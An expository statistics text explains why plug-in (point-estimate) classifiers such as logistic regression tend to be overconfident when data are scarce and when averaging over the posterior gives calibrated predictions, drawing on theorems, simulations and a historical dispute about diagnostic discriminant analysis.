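The MAP estimate depends on how the parameter is written, even when the model, data and prior beliefs stay the same. The coin's parameter could be the probability of heads θ or the log-odds φ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which correspond one-to-one. Under the uniform prior on θ, the posterior density after three heads was 4θ³, which peaks at θ = 1. The density of φ is this density multiplied by dθ/dφ = θ(1 − θ), because the change of scale stretches some intervals and compresses others. The result, 4θ⁴(1 − θ),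 peaks at θ = 0.8. If the parameter is instead the arcsine of √θ, the peak is at θ = 0.875. The plug-in prediction is the value of θ at the peak, so it is 1, 0.8 or 0.875 depending on the scale.

The marginalised prediction is 0.8 on every scale, provided the prior is transformed along with the parameter. The prediction is an average over the posterior, and changing the scale relabels the possible coins without changing how probable they are. A uniform prior on θ becomes a prior on φ with density θ(1 − θ), which is highest at even odds. A flat prior on φ would represent different beliefs, and the posterior after three heads would not have a finite total. The maximum likelihood estimate does not depend on the scale either, because the likelihood is not a density over parameters, but its predicted probability here is still 1.

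On the log-odds scale, the MAP plug-in and the exact marginalised prediction are both 0.8, so averaging seems to do nothing. The pairing argument does not apply because the posterior of φ is skewed, with its peak at 1.39 and its mean at 1.83. The long tail of high log-odds offsets the pull towards one half. A Laplace approximation removes that tail by replacing the posterior with a symmetric Gaussian centred at 1.39 with variance 1.25. Averaging over this Gaussian gives 0.75, which is closer to one half than the exact value of 0.8. A Laplace approximation is impossible on the scale of θ because the posterior peaks at the boundary θ = 1, where it is still rising.

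## Why are point-estimate classifiers overconfident when data are scarce?

Moving a prediction towards one half improves calibration only if the prediction was too extreme. Plug-in predictions from small samples usually are. In logistic regression, this happens because estimation error makes the fitted weight vector longer, which makes the logits of new cases too large in magnitude. Whether a sample is small depends on the number of cases per parameter, so a dataset of several thousand cases can still be small for a model with hundreds of parameters.

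### How estimation error inflates the logits

Suppose an event depends on a single feature, and its true logit is just x₁. A researcher who does not know this fits a model with 24 further features that have no effect. All the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With about 120 cases, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly 0.2, so the irrelevant coefficients come out at values such as 0.15 or −0.25 instead of 0. Even if the coefficient of x₁ is exactly right, the fitted logit of a new case has variance

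1 + 24 × 0.2² = 1.96

while the true logit has variance 1. The errors in the coefficients are as often negative as positive, but their squares add up.

Some cases have high fitted logits because their risk really is high, and others because estimation errors pushed their logits up. Among new cases with a fitted logit of 2.2, or a predicted probability of 0.9, the true logit averages only 2.2/1.96 = 1.12. The true logits vary around this average with variance 0.49, and averaging the logistic function over that spread gives an event frequency of about 0.74. The calibration slope is about 0.47.

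An unpenalised logistic regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on its training data, so the overconfidence does not show there. If multiplying all the fitted logits by a number other than 1 made the training outcomes more probable, the original fit would not have been the maximum likelihood estimate. In *Clinical correlates, procedural benchmarks, and reperfusion–outcome dissociation after mechanical thrombectomy*, which uses a registry of stroke patients, the two models for recovery after 90 days had slopes of 1.00 on the patients used to fit them. After a bootstrap correction, which refits a model to resampled patients to estimate its performance on new ones, the slopes were 0.56 and 0.47.

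In the invented example, the useful coefficient was exactly right, but in practice maximum likelihood also tends to exaggerate real effects. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent Gaussian features, or five cases per coefficient, and true logits with a variance of 5. For features with real effects, the fitted coefficients were on average about 1.5 times their true values. For irrelevant features, the fitted coefficients had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 under the classical formula. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated features.

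In this theory, the bias and the variability depend on the true coefficients only through the variance of the true logits, so the two figures can be combined. The fitted logits of new cases have a standard deviation of about 4.0, compared with 2.2 for the true logits. The event would occur in about 85% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.99.

Averaging over a Laplace approximation with a flat prior would correct only part of this error. The approximation is centred on the inflated coefficients, and its standard deviations are the standard errors that statistical software reports. For a typical irrelevant coefficient, the standard error stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated datasets. Even with a standard error of 4.5 for every coefficient, averaging lowers the predicted probability only from 0.99 to about 0.95. With this few cases per parameter, good calibration also requires a prior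 that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

### Separable data

Overconfidence is most extreme when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features is positive for every case with the event and negative for every case without it. For example, a logistic regression with one feature and no intercept might be fitted to four cases, where the event happened at x = 1 and x = 2 but not at x = −1 or x = −2. The likelihood is 0.41 with a weight of 1 and 0.99 with a weight of 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the weight grows, so no finite weight maximises it. The predicted probability of the event at x = 0.5 also rises towards 1, from 0.62 with a weight of 1 to 0.92 with a weight of 5, although the data contain no cases between −1 and 1.

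The same happens with any number of features. Once a weight vector separates the classes, doubling it makes every observed outcome more probable. In the simplest case, the coin that landed heads three times out of three, the maximum likelihood log-odds are infinite. *Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod* reports that there is also no finite estimate under quasi-complete separation, where some cases lie exactly on the boundary, and that complete separation is more likely in small samples.

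In practice, the software stops after a finite number of steps and returns large but finite weights. If it uses gradient descent, the direction of the weight vector settles while its length keeps growing, as Lyu, Zhou and Zhong explain in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025). The predicted probabilities then depend on when the program stopped. Averaging with a flat prior does not help, because the posterior has an infinite integral, as with a flat prior on the coin's log-odds. A Gaussian prior solves this problem by making very large weights improbable.

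Separation is common when there are many features. Even if the outcomes are coin flips, a model with many continuous features can almost always separate the classes when there are fewer than two cases per feature, as Thomas Cover showed in 1965. Informative features make separation easier. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied an example so noisy that even the true weights would misclassify 35% of cases. The training data were separable below about 2.4 cases per feature. In that range, the event occurred in only half of the new cases with a predicted probability of 0.75. When the weights are enormous, only cases almost exactly on the boundary get a prediction as moderate as 0.75, and the fitted model provides no information about those cases.

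### Overconfidence in a correct model with plenty of data

Separation might suggest that overconfidence is a problem only for models with too many parameters. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved otherwise. They assumed that a logistic model with d independent Gaussian features had generated the outcomes, and fitted the same kind of model to n cases by unpenalised maximum likelihood. They then let n and d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value. At every predicted probability p above one half, the true frequency is lower than p by an amount close to

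C(p) · d/n

where C(p) is positive and depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector. By symmetry, predictions below one half are too low. The average calibration error is also of order d/n.

The proof starts from an exact expression for the frequency of events among cases with prediction p. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the fitted weights, θ the angle between them and Z a standard Gaussian variable. The frequency is

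E[ σ( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ sin θ · Z ) ]

where σ⁻¹(p) is the fitted logit. If the fitted vector is too long or points in the wrong direction, the factor in front of this logit is below 1. The term with Z is the variation in the true logit among cases with the same prediction, and averaging over it brings the frequency still closer to one half. This is the calculation behind moderation, applied to the true logits of many cases instead of the uncertain logit of one.

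When the true weight vector has length 1, C(0.9) is about 1.3, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the factor in front of the logit. Events with a predicted probability of 0.9 therefore happen about 83% of the time with 20 cases per parameter, and nearly 89% of the time with 100. Bai and colleagues simulated models with 100 parameters and between 4 and 100 cases per parameter, and the simulated averages nearly matched their theoretical curves.

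The theorem is about models with many parameters. If d stays fixed while n grows, the calibration error at a given p is mostly random, of order 1/√n, and about as likely to be negative as positive. A single model with two or three coefficients may therefore be underconfident by chance. With many parameters, the random errors average out, leaving the systematic error.

Bai and colleagues also asked whether other link functions lead to overconfidence. These are other curves for turning the weighted sum into a probability, and in each case the researchers matched the fitted model to the curve that generated the data. If the curve is concave for all positive sums, as the logistic and probit curves are, the fitted model is overconfident at every p once d/n is small enough. But they also constructed a curve that is convex just above zero:

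½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for |z| ≤ 2π

Where the link function is convex, averaging over the remaining variation in z raises the frequency, and this can outweigh the effect of overlong weights. The resulting classifier was slightly underconfident, and only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. A link function must flatten out as it approaches 1, so no curve of this type can produce underconfidence at every p. The counterexample has little practical importance, but it shows that overconfidence is not universal.

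The Gaussian features are a stronger restriction, so Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, using the 3,072 pixel values as features. The model was overconfident on the test images. They then replaced the real labels with labels sampled from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the logistic model correct by construction. A model refitted to these labels was even more overconfident. Misspecification therefore cannot fully explain the overconfidence on the photographs.

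### Nearly equal accuracy, different calibration

Clarté and colleagues compared logistic regression with the marginalised prediction of a Bayesian classifier. Each case has d independent Gaussian features, scaled so that their sum weighted by the true weights, called the score, has variance 1. A case belongs to the positive class if its score plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ is positive, so the true probability follows a probit curve. The number of cases, n, and the number of features, d, both grow while n/d stays fixed. The Bayesian classifier is given τ and uses the distribution that generated the true weights as its prior.

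Sampling is a slow way to compute this posterior average when there are many features. Clarté and colleagues used approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that gives a posterior mean and variance for every weight. They then computed the prediction with the exact probit formula, replacing the 1 under the square root with τ². They proved that the result matches the exact Bayesian prediction for almost every new case as d grows.

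They also derived the calibration error of logistic regression. Let q be the variance of the fitted logit over new cases and m its covariance with the true score. Both are Gaussian. Among cases whose fitted logit is σ⁻¹(p), the true score therefore has mean (m/q)σ⁻¹(p) and variance 1 − m²/q. Adding the noise and asking how often the total is positive gives

calibration error at p = p − Φ( (m/q) σ⁻¹(p) / √(1 − m²/q + τ²) )

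A positive error at p above one half means overconfidence. The Bayesian prediction has exactly zero error at every p, which follows from a general result about averaging over a correct posterior.

At n/d = 10 and τ = 0.5, the test error was 0.174 for unpenalised logistic regression and 0.173 for the Bayesian classifier, while the true weights would have achieved 0.148. Despite their similar error rates, logistic regression was clearly overconfident and the Bayesian prediction was calibrated. At a threshold of one half, accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, because doubling them changes no decision. Both error rates imply a correlation of about 0.96 between the classifier's scores and the true ones, so the two weight vectors point in almost equally good directions. Calibration also depends on the length of the weight vector, and logistic regression made it too long.

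The comparison favours the Bayesian classifier, which was given the noise level, the prior and the shape of the probit curve. Logistic regression was slightly misspecified because it fitted a logistic curve to probit data. The effect of this mismatch is small. With τ = 2 and p = 0.75, the calibration error levels off at about 0.001 as n/d grows, whereas it shrinks to zero in Bai and colleagues' setting, which has no mismatch.

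Calibration is also an average, so it doesn't show how much individual cases vary. Clarté and colleagues found that among cases with the same logistic prediction, the true probabilities varied much more than the Bayesian predictions did. Correcting the logistic prediction for its average error would therefore bring it fairly close to the Bayesian prediction, but neither would be close to the true probability for every case, because ten cases per feature are too few to estimate it that accurately.

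### What a ridge penalty changes

A ridge penalty, also known as weight decay, adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average log loss, which shortens the fitted weights. In the formula for the calibration error, halving the weights without changing their direction halves m and divides q by four, so m/q doubles and m²/q stays the same. A prediction of 0.9 now requires stronger evidence, and a larger share of the cases that receive it have the event. As λ increases, overconfidence therefore shrinks to zero and then turns into underconfidence, as Clarté and colleagues found. A ridge penalty also changes the direction of the weights, so it does more than rescale the logits. Platt scaling and angular calibration, the method in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025), instead correct the probabilities after fitting.

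Practitioners usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data, and the score they use to compare them affects calibration. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ with the lowest classification error and the λ with the lowest log loss. The two gave nearly the same test error and test loss, but in most of the settings they examined, the classifier tuned for log loss was much less overconfident. With few cases per feature, it was mildly underconfident. Classification error is a poor way to choose the length of the weight vector because it does not change when all the weights are scaled by the same positive factor.

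With more cases per feature and more noise, however, tuning for error gave the better calibration. Tuning for log loss also increased the spread of the Bayesian predictions among cases with the same logistic prediction, so its probabilities were not necessarily better for individual cases. Bai and colleagues likewise note that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) derives the calibration and refinement parts of the loss separately for penalised logistic regression, so one can track each as λ varies.

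### Rare classes and strong predictors

Overconfidence depends on more than the number of cases per parameter. Lyu and colleagues studied separable data in which one class is rarer than the other. Each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and the classifier is the separating boundary with the widest margin, whose direction unpenalised logistic regression converges to. On new cases, the logits of each class follow a Gaussian that extends across the boundary. On the training cases, the fit pushes every logit that would fall short of the margin up to it, so the lower part of the Gaussian is missing. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in gene-expression, image and text data.

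This affects the rare class more, because moving its few training cases uses little of the total distortion that the fit can achieve. As a result, the boundary ends up closer to the centre of the rare class. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, the fit pushed more than half of that class's training logits up to the margin. In further simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, calibration worsened as the rare class became rarer, even with the boundary moved to equalise the error rates of the two classes. The length of the weights was fixed at 1 for these calibration results, so they leave out the unlimited growth that unpenalised logistic regression would add.

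Strong predictors can bring a medical model close to separation even when it has only ten coefficients. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used formula for the number of patients needed to develop a risk model with an average calibration slope of at least 0.90. They simulated correctly specified models to find how many patients are actually needed to reach that average and to keep the slope from falling below 0.80 in more than a fifth of repeated samples. They measured discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it.

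| AUC | Formula, 5% have the event | Needed, 5% have the event | Formula, 20% have the event | Needed, 20% have the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3,494 | 3,124 | 1,051 | 1,037 |
| 0.80 | 1,395 | 1,574 | 437 | 559 |
| 0.90 | 652 | 1,095 | 255 | 482 |

Better discrimination reduces the number of patients needed, but by much less than the formula implies. At an AUC of 0.90 and an event rate of 20%, models fitted to the recommended 255 patients had an average slope of only about 0.80. At an event rate of 5%, the recommended 652 patients include only about 33 with the event. About half of the models fitted to such samples gave at least one patient a logit beyond ±12, meaning a predicted risk within about 1 in 160,000 of 0 or 1. Such values almost never occurred at an AUC of 0.80 or less. The fitting routine reported success every time, so checking only for convergence would not have revealed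 these extreme predictions.

Liang and colleagues also fitted a stroke model with 15 coefficients to 1,492 patients, the number that the formula recommends. The bootstrap-corrected calibration slope was 0.80 without a penalty and 1.01 with a ridge penalty, while the AUC was 0.796 without the penalty and 0.794 with it. As in the comparison by Clarté and colleagues, the models differed greatly in calibration but separated the classes almost equally well.

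## When is a marginalised prediction guaranteed to be calibrated?

The marginalised prediction that Clarté and colleagues studied was calibrated because its prior and model matched the process that generated the data. Whenever they match, the laws of probability alone guarantee calibration, for any kind of model and any number of training cases.

### The calibration theorem

Suppose a random draw from the prior fixes θ, and the model with this θ then generates both the training set D and the outcome Y of a new case with features x. Let T stand for all the information behind the prediction, namely D and x. The marginalised prediction M is the probability of the event given T:

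M = P(Y = 1 | T)

This is what the integral over the posterior computes, provided that x by itself carries no information about θ. To find how often the event happens among all cases with M = p, one can take its probability for each T separately and average over the values of T that lead to p:

P(Y = 1 | M = p) = E[ P(Y = 1 | T) | M = p ] = E[ M | M = p ] = p

The first equality is the rule of iterated expectation, which applies because T determines M. The second substitutes the definition of M. So the event occurs in a fraction p of all cases with marginalised probability p. Li (2007) proves this for predictions within an interval in *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features*, and notes that the average is over both the data and the parameters drawn from the prior.

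If 20,000 coins have probabilities of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is tossed three times, all four possible numbers of heads are equally common. The table gives the expected results of a fourth toss.

| Heads in three tosses | Coins | Heads on the fourth toss | Marginalised prediction | Plug-in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
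| 2 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 |

Of the 5,000 coins that show three heads, 80% land heads again. The marginalised prediction of 0.8 is therefore calibrated, and the plug-in prediction of 1 is wrong for 1,000 coins.

The result depends on how the coins were chosen. If every coin has a 0.99 probability of heads, three tosses give three heads 97% of the time. The marginalised prediction is still 0.8, because the uniform prior gives little weight to coins this biased. The next toss lands heads 99% of the time, so the prediction is badly underconfident.

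T must also include everything that influenced the analysis. Li studied what happens when an analyst keeps only the features most correlated with the outcome, then averages over the posterior without accounting for the discarded ones. In one simulation, the analyst had 200 training cases and kept 10 of 10,000 features. Among the 263 test cases with a predicted probability above 0.9, the average prediction was 0.945, but only 59% had the event. Li's correction adds to T the fact that the discarded features had weak correlations with the outcome. With the correction, only two of the 2,000 predictions exceeded 0.8. Some overconfidence remained, which Li attributed to the sampling algorithm. The correction barely changed the error rate.

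The theorem applies to parameters as well as outcomes, so programmers can use it to test software. They draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it and compute the posterior. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the manual for the Bayesian program Stan, explains that over many repetitions, a 90% posterior interval should contain the drawn value 90% of the time. If it does not, the code or the approximation contains an error.

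### Dawid's sequential theorem

The best-known theorem on this subject, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concerns a different situation, in which a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, learns the outcome, and updates. The forecaster's probabilities all come from one joint distribution over all possible outcomes. Someone then selects days by any rule that does not use the outcome of the day in question, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a wet one. If the number of selected days grows without limit, the difference between the proportion of those days with rain and their average forecast tends to zero, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

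In the proof, Dawid divides the forecast error on each selected day (the outcome minus the forecast) by the number of days selected so far. Given the past, each of these terms has an expected value of zero, so their running total is a martingale. Its variance stays bounded because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum. The total therefore converges, which implies that the average forecast error tends to zero.

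Dawid's theorem requires neither independence between days nor a parametric model. It applies to a single long sequence with feedback, so it implies little about small samples. The iterated-expectation argument instead applies to many separate draws of a parameter and a small dataset. In Dawid's own example, the coin with a uniform prior, the marginalised forecast converges to the true probability for any fixed coin, so it is calibrated in the long run. But the plug-in forecast converges to the same value, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer averaging.

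Dawid found his theorem troubling. It implies that forecasters who obey the laws of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far, and that it is inconsistent for them to recalibrate their own sequential forecasts. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that no forecasting distribution is calibrated under every possible truth. Any such distribution is miscalibrated if the true probability of rain is a + ½ whenever the forecast a is at most ½, and 1 − a whenever the forecast is higher. Rain then follows 80% of the forecasts of 30% and 10% of the forecasts of 90%.

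The sequential result relies on the forecaster learning the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that without this feedback a forecaster can expect calibration only under a further condition. This matters for a classifier trained once and then applied to thousands of cases, because all those cases share the same θ. Suppose a coin has landed heads on all three tosses so far, and someone predicts 0.8 for each of its next 10,000 tosses. The proportion of heads will be close to that coin's own θ, which has posterior mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.16. The prediction is right on average over such coins, but probably not for this one. With many features, the errors for different cases can average out within one test set, which is why Clarté and colleagues could prove calibration for a single large training set.

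### The cost of the plug-in prediction

The marginalised prediction also has the lowest expected Brier score and log loss of any prediction based on the same information. Let q be some other prediction for a case with information T. The event has probability M given T, so the algebra that splits the Brier score into calibration and refinement gives

M(1 − q)² + (1 − M)q² = M(1 − M) + (q − M)²

The term M(1 − M) is the expected loss of the marginalised prediction itself. The excess loss of the plug-in prediction is therefore exactly the square of the difference between the two probabilities. For log loss, the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

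M ln(M/q) + (1 − M) ln((1 − M)/(1 − q))

Both are zero only if q = M, so a point estimate can match the marginalised prediction on these scores only if it gives the same probability.

The Brier score and log loss can penalise the same error very differently. In the example with five training cases in each of two Gaussian classes, averaging lowered a probability from 0.9997 to 0.975. If 0.975 is correct, using 0.9997 instead raises the expected Brier score by 2.5%, from 0.0243 to 0.0249, and the expected log loss by 71%, from 0.117 to 0.200.

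John Aitchison proved the corresponding result for probability densities in *Goodness of prediction fit* (1975). When the true parameter comes from the prior, the density averaged over the posterior has the smallest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) describes the plug-in density as the conventional choice until then. The averaged density usually lies outside the model. For instance, an average of Gaussians with different means is not one of the Gaussians in the model, so no point estimate can reproduce it.

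George and colleagues also recount a 1978 argument by Hirotugu Akaike that does not require a correct prior. Because −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that, whatever the outcome, the log loss of an averaged probability is never more than the average log loss of the individual probabilities. After three heads, the marginalised prediction has a log loss of 0.22 if the next toss is heads and 1.61 if it is tails, while a θ drawn at random from the posterior has an average loss of 0.25 for heads and 2.08 for tails. However, this only shows that averaging beats a random draw from the posterior on average, and the best-fitting setting may do better than a typical draw.

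### Why the advantage belongs to small samples

For the uniformly drawn coins, one can calculate the cost of the plug-in prediction at every sample size. After h heads in n tosses, the two predictions differ by

h/n − (h + 1)/(n + 2) = (2h − n) / (n(n + 2))

Every h from 0 to n is equally likely, so the average of (2h − n)² is n(n + 2)/3. The plug-in prediction's Brier score is therefore 1/(3n(n + 2)) higher, on average, than the marginalised prediction's. The marginalised prediction's average score is still 1/(6(n + 2)) higher than it would be if each coin's θ were known, and no method can avoid this gap without knowing θ.

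| Tosses | Unavoidable loss from not knowing θ | Extra loss of the plug-in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.0028 |
| 30 | 0.0052 | 0.00035 |
| 300 | 0.00055 | 0.000004 |

The extra loss is 2/n times the unavoidable loss, where n is the number of tosses. It is two thirds of the unavoidable loss with three tosses and less than 1% of it with 300.

The same rates apply to any regular model with a fixed number of parameters. The posterior variance s² of a new case's logit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Expanding the logistic function around the mean logit μ gives

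M ≈ σ(μ) + ½ σ″(μ) s²

so averaging changes the probability by an amount of order 1/n. The posterior's skewness can also separate its mean from its peak, but that effect is of order 1/n too. The excess Brier score is the square of the difference, so it is of order 1/n². The error in the estimated logit is larger, of order 1/√n, and costs both predictions a loss of order 1/n.

Log loss behaves the same way. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) gives the expected divergence of the averaged density as d/(2n) to first order for any prior, where d is the number of parameters. The advantage over the plug-in density appears only at order 1/n². In Aitchison's Gaussian example with known variance, the advantage is about 1/(4n²).

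Whether there is anything to gain at that order depends on the model. According to *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities* (2015), some predictive density improves on the plug-in density for large n unless a quantity called the mean mixture curvature is zero. Roughly, this measures how far averages of the model's distributions fall outside the model. It is zero for a coin, because averaging the distributions of several coins gives the distribution of another coin. A suitable point estimate, such as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, can therefore give the same prediction as averaging. An average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so no single parameter estimate can reproduce it.

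Averaging keeps its advantage at larger sample sizes when the goal is a joint probability for many future outcomes. Suppose we use n observations from a Gaussian with known variance to jointly predict n more. The expected divergence is 0.50 for the plug-in density and ½ ln 2, or 0.35, for the averaged one, however large n is. The plug-in density treats the future observations as independent, although they share the same unknown mean. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* proves that averaging also has the lower risk in more general models.

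The gap between plug-in and marginalised predictions need not vanish for single outcomes either if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. Each of the d coefficients contributes variance of order 1/n to a logit, so the logit's variance is of order d/n. The results of Bai and colleagues imply a minimum size for the gap. With 20 cases per parameter, events with a plug-in probability of 0.9 happened about 83% of the time. If the true weights come from the prior, the marginalised predictions for those cases must also average about 0.83, because they are calibrated even within a group chosen by its plug-in prediction. The difference of about 0.07 is the same with 2,000 cases and 100 parameters as with 2 million cases and 100,000 parameters, so even millions of cases can be a small sample if the model has enough parameters.

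### Guarantees for a fixed parameter

A frequentist statistician treats θ as fixed and asks how a method performs over repeated datasets drawn from that θ. If θ is a coin's probability of heads, the next toss lands heads with probability θ whatever the earlier tosses were. So only a prediction equal to θ is calibrated, and no method can always produce that prediction.

Even without a calibration guarantee, the marginalised prediction can have the better expected score. After three tosses, its expected squared distance from θ is [1 − θ(1 − θ)]/25, compared with θ(1 − θ)/3 for the plug-in prediction. The marginalised prediction therefore has the better expected Brier score if θ lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the worse one outside that range. Its expected log loss is lower for every coin except those that always land the same way, because the plug-in prediction's expected log loss is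 infinite for all other coins.

Some continuous models allow much stronger guarantees. Aitchison's result for the Gaussian with known variance and a flat prior holds whatever the true mean, so it does not depend on believing the prior. *Admissible predictive density estimation* proves that if a predictive density for this problem is not an average over some posterior, another predictive density has expected divergence at least as low for every mean and lower for some. Plug-in densities that depend on the data are never such averages, so all of them can be improved on in this way.

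Averaging can also give exactly correct frequencies. Suppose an analyst has five observations from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and wants a limit that the next observation will exceed 5% of the time. The plug-in limit is the sample mean plus 1.645 sample standard deviations, and the next observation exceeds it 10.4% of the time. Averaging under a prior proportional to 1/v, where v is the variance, gives a Student t density. The next observation exceeds the limit from this density exactly 5% of the time, whatever the true mean and variance.

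Statisticians call such a prior a predictive probability-matching prior. Sweeting (2008), in *On predictive probability matching priors*, explains that exact matching is possible in models with a suitable symmetry, such as the Gaussian, where shifting and rescaling the data merely shifts and rescales the parameters. In other regular models, the frequency with which a new observation exceeds a limit of nominal probability α is

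α − B(α, θ)/n

plus smaller terms, where B depends on the prior. A matching prior makes B zero for every θ. The difficulty is that the prior that achieves this usually changes with α, so a prior that is right for 5% limits may be wrong for 20% limits. If a model has one parameter and some prior works at every α, Datta and colleagues showed in 2000 that it must be the Jeffreys prior. Sweeting could not construct a two-parameter example without the special symmetry, and concluded that such priors are rare. An older type of matching concerns intervals for the parameter instead of the next observation. There too the Jeffreys prior gives approximately correct frequencies in one-parameter models, as *Objective Priors* (2011) explains.

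Since exact matching is rarely possible, Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, look for the prior that comes closest. They differentiate B with respect to α and take the root mean square of the derivative over all levels. Dividing this by n gives an upper bound on the leading error in frequency at any level. With one parameter, the Jeffreys prior minimises this bound. With several, the best prior may depend on the data, which departs from the usual Bayesian rule that the prior is chosen before seeing the data. They accept this because they want accurate frequencies in repeated use, as in assessing insurance or climate risks.

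One example is a Gaussian whose mean and variance both equal θ, for which no prior matches at every level. With 50 observations, the bound under the Jeffreys prior is about half a percentage point. The bound is 8.5 percentage points under a prior proportional to θ², which other authors had derived so that a type of interval for θ would have correct frequencies. Both priors give averaged predictions from the same model and data, so averaging alone does not ensure good frequencies.

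This theory is for continuous outcomes and does not carry over easily to classifiers. The nearest equivalent for a coin would be a prediction that equals θ on average over repeated datasets. Under the uniform prior, the average prediction is (nθ + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 0.79 for three tosses of the 0.99 coin. Only h/n, the maximum likelihood plug-in, averages to θ for every coin, so requiring this property means predicting heads with certainty after three heads in three tosses.

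## What have comparisons on small datasets found?

No theorem guarantees that averaging will help when a classifier's true parameters were not drawn from the analyst's prior, so statisticians have tested it by simulation, where they know the true probabilities or can hold back thousands of test cases. The most informative comparisons use the same model, data and prior, and change only whether the prediction comes from a point estimate or an average.

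### A dispute about medical diagnosis

In the 1970s, statisticians proposed Gaussian discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own Gaussian density, as an aid to medical diagnosis. With small samples, the plug-in and averaged versions could give the same patient very different odds. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace had seen a similar difference in the 1960s when they studied who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, with the averaged method giving smaller log-odds than the plug-in method.

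Aitchison, Habbema and Kay (1977), in *A Critical Comparison of Two Methods of Statistical Discrimination*, asked whether the averaged or the point-estimate version was more realistic. Aitchison's 1975 result about densities suggested the averaged one, and their simulation strongly supported this. They also made specific recommendations for diagnostic practice.

Moran and Murphy (1979), in *A Closer Look at Two Alternative Methods of Statistical Discrimination*, replied that the comparison had been misleading and unfair to the plug-in method. They found that standard bias corrections made the two methods more comparable. Murphy worked out the details in his doctoral thesis, *On classical and other methods of discriminant analysis and estimation of log-odds* (1981). He called the 1977 simulation limited but agreed that averaging had been distinctly superior in it.

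The bias arises because the plug-in log-odds depend on the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. Suppose a feature has a true variance of 1, and two equally likely samples give estimates of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates average 1, but their inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. If two classes share a covariance matrix and each has n training cases with d features, the plug-in log-odds are too large on average by a factor of

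(2n − 2)/(2n − d − 3)

With 12 cases per class and 8 features, this factor is 22/13, or 1.69. Dividing every log-odds by 1.69 removes the bias without any prior or averaging.

Murphy compared the plain plug-in, the corrected plug-in and the averaged method by the mean squared error of their log-odds. With equal sample sizes and a shared covariance matrix, all three agree on the class of every case and differ only in how strongly they favour it. The error rate in the table is the lowest any classifier could achieve. The last column gives the squared error of giving every case even odds, calculated from Murphy's formula for the true log-odds.

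| Lowest possible error rate | Features | Cases per class | Plug-in | Corrected plug-in | Averaged | Even odds for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 12 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 8 | 48 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 8 | 12 | 70 | 18 | 9.3 | 40 |
| 5% | 8 | 48 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 40 |
| 5% | 16 | 12 | 2,270 | 93 | 26 | 40 |

With 12 cases per class, the correction removed 86 to 97% of the gap between the plain plug-in and the averaged method. Moran and Murphy were therefore right that most of the apparent advantage came from a bias a frequentist could correct. But averaging still had the smallest error, and with 16 features its error was less than a third of the corrected plug-in's. With 48 cases per class, their errors were almost equal.

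The error figures for the averaged method are less precise than those for the two plug-in methods. Murphy had exact formulas for the plug-in errors but had to estimate the averaged method's error from 100 simulated training sets. When he estimated the plug-in errors the same way, the results ranged from 0.60 to 1.43 times the exact values. The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, because averaging also had the smallest error in every setting when all three errors were estimated by simulation.

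Correcting the bias does not remove the overconfidence. In the first row of the table, a regression of the true log-odds on the corrected ones would have a slope of 1.4/(1.4 + 3.5), or about 0.28. The corrected log-odds are right on average for any given case, but their random errors spread them too widely, as in the earlier example of a logistic regression with 24 irrelevant features. Averaging does not fully solve the problem either. In that row, predicting even odds for every case would have scored better than all three methods. The prior is flat over the class means, so it treats widely separated classes as quite plausible and suits heavily overlapping classes poorly.

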